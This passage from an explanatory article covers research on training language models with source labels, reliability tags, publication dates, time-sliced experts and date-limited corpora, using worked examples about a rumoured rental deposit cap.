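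$$-\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $c$ is the name of the site. The source now appears in the sum, which it doesn't in ordinary training.

A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The labels also made the model easier to steer. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the web address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content.

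The labels helped even when they gave no information about a site's reputation. When Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, the average benchmark score was the same. They conclude that labels help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

For the deposit cap, perfect frequency matching with labels would give these results:

| Label before the question | Documents saying two months | Probability of two months |
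|---|---|---|
| Institutional site | 2,000 of 2,000 | 100% |
| Any other site | 4,000 of 13,000 | 31% |
| None | 6,000 of 15,000 | 40% |

Labels let a model separate the official account from the popular one, but they don't make it give the official one by default. Someone still has to put the right label in the prompt or train the model to act as if it were there. Labels also don't correct outdated information. If parliament had cut the cap, 2,000 of the 2,500 institutional documents would still state the old cap.

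Other labels can work about as well as site names. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with either full web addresses or detailed scores for educational value needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores rounded to three levels had no noticeable effect, which suggests that a simple "official" or "unofficial" label might be too coarse. *Introspective X Training* (2026) also uses quality labels, but reports that they were noisier for general text than for mathematics, code and science.

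Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial languages with labels were worse than those trained without them at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. The same problem could affect short questions from users, such as a tenant's one-line question about deposits.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gave every document an identifier during pretraining and then taught the model to cite that identifier with its answer. A tenant could then see that an answer came from a forum, but the model would not necessarily give the forum less weight.

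### Can a model learn which label to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model's experience with a source affects how much it learns from that source later. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

1. The model read statements that made-up names stood for famous people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about those names. Each statement carried one of two random tags. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.
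2. The model read new statements with both tags, but no questions and answers about the new names.

The researchers then asked about the new names. The model answered better when the statement had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage showed which tag to trust. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

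One result doesn't fit the others. When asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages.

As in the earlier experiment with made-up newspapers, the model gave more weight to sources that agreed with other text. So if most training text contradicted official sources, the model might learn to give more weight to sources that repeat popular errors.

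Marking rumours as unreliable may not stop a model from believing them either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that could easily recognise a disclaimer calling a document false, but still came to believe the document when researchers trained them on it. The disclaimers weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. The deposit rumour is plausible, so removing the posts or reducing their weight would probably work better than a warning label.

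### Objections to ranking sources

Giving reliable sources more weight requires someone to decide which sources are reliable. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compiled a list of government and non-profit web addresses, and two of its researchers checked that each address was genuine. The list includes official Dutch and Russian government sites. Ready-made ratings also depend on someone's judgment. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets, as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

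Choosing which sources to trust is easier for institutional facts than for news, because parliament is by definition the authority on the deposit cap, though not on whether the cap lowers rents. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a single rating per source misses this difference, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. Leaving the corpus unweighted also favors some sources, because those that publish the most have the most influence.

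Institutions can also be wrong or captured. Giving official sites extra weight would have given the revised CDC page on vaccines more influence, and it would add to the influence state media already have because they publish so much. Models may already defer too much to apparent authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that calling the source of a wrong answer "verified" misled models more than a user's endorsement did. Training a model not to defer to users doesn't necessarily stop it from deferring to a misleading source.

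One approach is to let evidence decide the answer and use reliability labels only to adjust the model's confidence and its decision to search further. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested this by training a small fact-checking model on examples with the labels swapped. In four of six settings, the training made the model 7–35% less likely to change its verdict when only the labels changed. The approach suits medicine better than law, because the trials exist independently of the medical guideline, while the Act is itself the evidence for the deposit cap.

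Models also memorise repeated text word for word more easily. This is partly an advantage for statutes, because their exact wording matters. But a model that has memorised a repealed section may quote it fluently and make an outdated answer more convincing.

The most serious objection is that giving institutions more weight would reduce the influence of minority views that later prove right. Suppose 9,000 documents, a third of them institutional, recommend a treatment, and 1,000 by outside critics dispute it. Counting the institutional documents three times would cut the critics' share from 10% to 6.25%. If a trial later proved the critics right, the weighting would have made the model less accurate about the treatment, although more accurate about what institutions recommended.

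Also giving journals extra weight would help critics who publish there, but *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that peer reviewers' judgements of quality vary widely. Labels are a better solution than repetition. Repeating a guideline makes a model more likely to give its advice whatever the question, while a model trained with labels could learn both what the guideline recommends and what its critics argue.

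## Can dates be built into training?

Researchers have built dates into the training of small and medium-sized models, which then answer questions about particular years somewhat better. This helps models avoid giving outdated answers and applying new rules to old cases. It doesn't help against a recent rumour about a law and may give the rumour more weight, because the posts repeating it carry the current year while most copies of the law carry older dates.

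### Putting the year before the text

Date conditioning works like the source labels described earlier, with a year in place of a website's name. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, took T5, an existing Google model, and trained it further on sentences from a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. Before each sentence they put a prefix such as "year: 2014". They hid a name or date in the sentence and trained the model to fill the gap, which means reducing

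$$-\log p(y \mid x, t)$$

where $y$ is the hidden text, $x$ is the rest of the sentence and $t$ is the year. A model trained without $t$ reads that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and also that he plays for the Lakers, and has to split the probability between them. The prefix lets it connect each team with particular years.

To test recall, the researchers wrote 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about facts that changed over time. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ...", the answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The table shows F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

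| Training | Queries about 2010–2018 | Queries about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, year before each sentence | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gain from the prefix was modest but grew with model size. Across all years, the smallest model gained nothing and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, gained 2.1 points. The model without dates often named whoever had been more prominent in the training news, which is consistent with the volume effect. Asked who headed New York City's government in 2016, it answered Michael Bloomberg, while the model with dates correctly answered Bill de Blasio.

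Including dates also reduced the training needed to update a model. When Dhingra and colleagues added news from 2019, the model with dates needed only 10,000 further training steps on a mixture of new and old text to match 300,000 steps of retraining, and it kept its older facts. The model without dates lost accuracy on earlier years as it learned from the 2019 news.

### Why a date can strengthen a rumour

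In the deposit example, 6,000 documents state the two-month cap. Suppose people wrote them at a steady rate over twenty years, or 300 a year. If the model matches frequencies within each year, a question labelled with the current year gives these results:

| What parliament did | Correct answer, no dates | Correct answer, current year as label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but 9,000 posts this year say one month | 6,000 of 15,000 (40%) | 300 of 9,300 (3%) |
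| Cut the cap to one month this year | 1,500 of 7,500 (20%) | 1,500 of 1,500 (100%) |

Source weighting, by contrast, helps against the rumour but doesn't help the model that missed the reform. A label giving both source and year could help in both cases, as long as official bodies published something about the cap that year.

The 100% is too optimistic, because the year of publication is not always the period a text describes. An article from 2014 may discuss a law from 1990 or a reform planned for 2016. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their news collection, only 3.9% of sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% named the year of publication. For the other 96%, the prefix gives an approximate date. This works reasonably well for news, which is mostly about the present, but less well for a textbook that explains how the law developed.

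Dates may also help least with the facts that last longest. The model trained without dates did better than the single-year models when an answer stayed true for many years, and worse when it stayed true for less than five years. The model with prefixes fell between the two. A deposit cap that parliament set in 2004 is an example of a long-lasting fact.

### Setting a finished model to a chosen year

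Retraining a large model with dates is expensive, so other researchers have tried to adjust models after pretraining. These adjustments can build on the way ordinary models already respond to years. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Time Have Its Place?* that certain attention heads, the components that pass information between words, become active when a question contains a phrase such as "In 2004". Disabling these heads harmed recall of facts tied to a time but not of facts that never change.

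In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. It scored 17.2 against the facts of 2022 and 55.9 when answers from any year counted as correct. The model had evidently learned many answers without learning which were current.

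They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 undated questions with the answers for 2022. They chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, to bring out what it knew instead of teaching it new facts. On other questions, the score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Fine-tuning on answers from random years had no comparable effect, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

Adding "as of" 2022 to each question, along with five examples, did almost as well, raising the score to 27.4. This prompt put the year right next to the question and showed the model how to use it, which may explain why it helped even though a date in the system prompt seldom changes a model's use of tense.

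The method also worked for earlier years. Setting the model to 2010 raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. The best results came from setting it to 2019 rather than to its cutoff year. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text about the latest facts.

Moving the whole model to one year has a drawback for legal questions. A model set to 2026 should be better at giving the cap for a lease signed that March, but it may be more likely to apply the same cap to a lease from 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model to state the year of its latest knowledge before each answer. This scored slightly lower for 2022 (25.7), but the user can see which year the answer is meant to fit.

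Resetting a model to an earlier date also doesn't remove what it learned from later text. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) took a small model trained on text up to 2022, trained it further on text from earlier years, and measured how well it predicted the names of 310 national leaders around the time they took office. Two years before the leaders' inaugurations, the reset model still gave their names a higher probability than a model that had never been trained on later text. It also gave too high a probability to the term "COVID-19".

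### Separate models for separate periods

Another approach keeps the periods apart from the start. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013–2024 into six two-year slices and trained a model with 480 million weights, which they call an expert, on each. For a question about 2018, the system switches off every expert trained on later text and combines the predictions of the rest:

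$$p(w) = \sum_{k} a_k \, p_k(w)$$

Here $p_k(w)$ is the probability that expert $k$ gives to the next token $w$, and the weights $a_k$ add up to 1.

On 10,063 questions whose answers depend on the year, the system's best versions were about 3% more accurate than ordinary open models with three billion weights that were given the year in the prompt. But on general benchmarks, the system did 5.6% worse than a single model trained on all the text at once. Faro and colleagues call this the "curse of time-awareness". Each expert learned from only a fraction of the text, as little as 8.7 billion tokens for 2013–2014.

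The simplest version of the system gives every expert equal weight, which has an interesting consequence for commentary. If the deposit rumour spread in 2024, only the newest expert would have learned it. Suppose that expert gives the true cap 3% and the five older ones give it 100%. The average is then

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 0.03}{6} \approx 0.84$$

so the true cap wins easily, however many posts appeared in 2024. If parliament had really cut the cap in 2023, the same averaging would leave the new cap with only about 17%. Giving each period one vote protects lasting rules from a burst of talk, but it also protects rules that parliament has abolished. Faro and colleagues' better versions learn the weights instead, and their tests involved dated facts, not rumours.

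### Training only on text from before a date

The strictest method is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers in finance have done most of this work, to avoid look-ahead bias. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents two series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with one model of each for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger series.

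Other researchers have used much older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, most of it books from Harvard's library. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did the same for Polish with text from 1800 to 1918, about four-fifths of it from newspapers and magazines. Both papers describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained with several cutoff dates in the early twentieth century.

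| Models | Cutoffs | Weights in the largest model | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time Machine GPT* | Every year, 2011–2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion tokens per model |
| ChronoGPT | Every year, 1999–2024 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion tokens up to 1999, then 65 billion more |
| *DatedGPT* | Every year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| Kelly and colleagues' series | Every year, 2013–2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens by 2024 |
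| Ranke-4B | Between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |

For recent cutoffs, the date limit itself seems to lower benchmark scores only slightly. Kelly and colleagues' 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size. They describe the sacrifice as "very little", which understates an 11-point gap. But their model's text runs to 2024, so it lacks little recent writing, and most of the gap must come from something else, such as the amount and variety of its training text. In *DatedGPT*, where every model had the same training budget, average scores ranged only from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 one.

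Earlier cutoffs weaken a model much more because there is so little text. For the years before 2000, He and colleagues had only 7 billion tokens, and the first ChronoBERT went through its text more than 70 times. TypewriterLM chose the sensible ending to an everyday story 36.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 65.9% for a modern model with four billion weights. Part of that gap is due to the stories' modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a selection of the stories in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and the modern model fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

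Recall is the more serious weakness. The best version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights and a cutoff of 1930, reached 34.5% after fine-tuning. Even a perfectly dated model is of little use for finding out what the law was in 1900 if it can't recall the law.

Fine-tuning can also bring modern knowledge back into the model if people or chatbots today write the example answers. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers made from the words of a historical document plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". *DatedGPT* used a similar rule to write about 60,000 questions and answers for each year.

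### Comparing answers with and without later text

A yearly series could provide a much better test of the deposit rumour than successive versions of a commercial chatbot, which differ in many ways besides their cutoffs. The test would need three steps:

1. Choose a rule that stayed the same from 2013 to 2024 but that many people began to misreport in, say, 2019.
2. Ask the model for each year about the rule, and compare the probabilities it gives to the true and the false version.
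3. Repeat this with similar rules that nobody misreported, to see how much the answers vary from year to year anyway.

If models became less likely to give the true version from 2019 onwards, and only for the misreported rule, the new text would probably be the cause. Kelly and colleagues have released their training data, so researchers could then count the true and false statements in each year's text.

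Kelly and colleagues trained their model on text in date order and saved a copy after each year's text, so the newest text always came last. Text from late in training may have extra influence, which would make recent commentary seem to carry more weight than it does in an ordinary model. *DatedGPT* avoids this problem by training each year's model from scratch, but its models are smaller and may not know the rule at all.

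Finance researchers have already made a comparison of this kind with forecasts. In *DatedGPT*, training on text from after the outcome gave most models a clear advantage in predicting share-price movements. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports only a modest difference. It presents the time-limited models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound, so a weak result may reflect a weak model.

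A model with an early cutoff contains no later commentary but still reflects the commentary of its own time. Kocur's models reproduce the antisemitism of the Polish press before 1918. Given only the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced text in the style of a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory figures. Such a model can show how people wrote before a debate began, but not what the law would look like without public opinion.

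### Missing dates, false dates and reposts

All of these methods depend on knowing when a text appeared. Kelly and colleagues describe the dates in FineWeb as publication dates, but *DatedGPT* and *TiMoE*, which used a filtered part of the same corpus, treat them as crawl dates.

Mistaking a crawl date for a writing date is mostly harmless for a model with a strict cutoff. If a crawler fetched a 1990s page in 2015, the page enters the 2015 model's training data late, but it contains no information from after the cutoff. The mistake does more harm with date conditioning, because the model learns to associate the old page with 2015. If 500 outdated pages about the two-month cap were labeled with the year of the reform, the new cap's share under that label would fall from 100% to 75% (1,500 of 2,000 pages). Old copies of Wikipedia in new crawls show that reposts are common enough for this to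 matter.

Dates that are too early have the opposite effect and let later text into the training data. Libraries often file a magazine under the year of its first issue, so later issues passed Luo and colleagues' filter. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a volume misdated in this way. Talkie could name the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff.

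Kocur made the most thorough check. Before cleaning, 331 documents in a collection that supposedly ended in 1918 contained the word "Hitler". A separate check of where 3,978 documents came from found 13 scans from a collection of modern editions, none of which had been revealed by the catalogue's date field. Another source filed translations under the period of the original, so 11 volumes of a late-1930s translation of Proust ended up in the training text. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the collection by size, but estimates that later writing still makes up 0.04–0.38% of the text.

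Dates inside a document can be just as misleading. Scanning software misread 1289 as 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a loan from 1908 had a repayment schedule running to 1968. A filter that removed every document mentioning a later year would have thrown out both, although neither contains knowledge of the future.

Better cataloguing would not solve the problem of rules that nobody restates. A minor regulation from 1987 may still be in force even though no document from 2026 mentions it. A model trained on dated text would have to infer from older documents that the rule still applies. Dhingra and colleagues' model had some ability to do this. When asked about years after its training, its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had stayed the same. But a long record of stability can't show whether parliament repealed the regulation last month.

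### Recording when a rule was in force

For institutional facts, the useful information is a validity interval, meaning the date a rule took effect and the date another replaced it. Official bodies often record both. If the imaginary parliament cut the deposit cap, the record might look like this:

| Cap | In force from | Replaced on | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1 July 2004 | 1 January 2026 | Leases signed before 2026 |
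| One month | 1 January 2026 | No replacement recorded | Leases signed from 2026 |

The interval links the two-month cap to every year from 2004 until 2026, including years in which nobody wrote about it, while a publication date would link it only to 2004. A developer could turn the record into 22 training sentences, one for each year, such as "In 2015, the legal maximum deposit was two months' rent".

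Two of the projects described above come close to this. Dhingra and colleagues built their queries from Wikidata, a public database that gives start and end dates for many facts, and wrote a separate query for each year a fact was true. They included some of these in training, but only one for every thousand news sentences, mainly to teach the model the format. Zhao and colleagues gave every answer $a$ a start $t_s$ and an end $t_e$, so that the correct answers at time $t$ are

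$$\{a : t_s \le t \le t_e\}$$

In their main experiments, though, they fine-tuned each model on the answers for a single year, so the fine-tuning data never included a fact changing over time. Both projects also mostly covered subjects such as sports teams and office holders, not statutes or guidelines.

Zhao and colleagues' definition would need to change for law. They count an answer as correct if someone asks the question during the interval. But if a court decides a dispute in 2026 about a lease from 2023, the old cap still applies even though it has ended. The training sentence should therefore include the date of the lease, which is why the table needs its last column. Someone still has to work out which event determines the applicable rule, as with the date filters used in legal search.

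Official statistics need two dates, one for the period they describe and one for their release. Without the release date, a model can't learn that the first and revised figures for a quarter's growth were both official. Guidelines need the name of the issuing body as well, because two medical societies can recommend different treatments at the same time.

A blank end date means only that nobody had recorded a replacement when the developer collected the data, but it is also easy to misread as a sign that the rule will last. Dhingra and colleagues assumed that a fact with no start date had been true from the beginning of the period they studied, and they acknowledge that such gaps can produce wrong queries. For text with no official record, a model might estimate how long a statement will stay true. *Chronocept* (2025) cites earlier research on predicting the validity periods of sentences.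 Such estimates may suit news, but parliament's timetable is hard to predict from the wording of an Act.

Validity intervals don't remove the need for source weighting either. If each counted equally, 9,000 posts would far outweigh twenty-two generated sentences. The developer would have to repeat or paraphrase the sentences, or mark them as official and teach the model to rely on that mark when someone asks what the law is. Internet standards would be a good test case, because researchers could check every answer against the publisher's record of which standards have been replaced.
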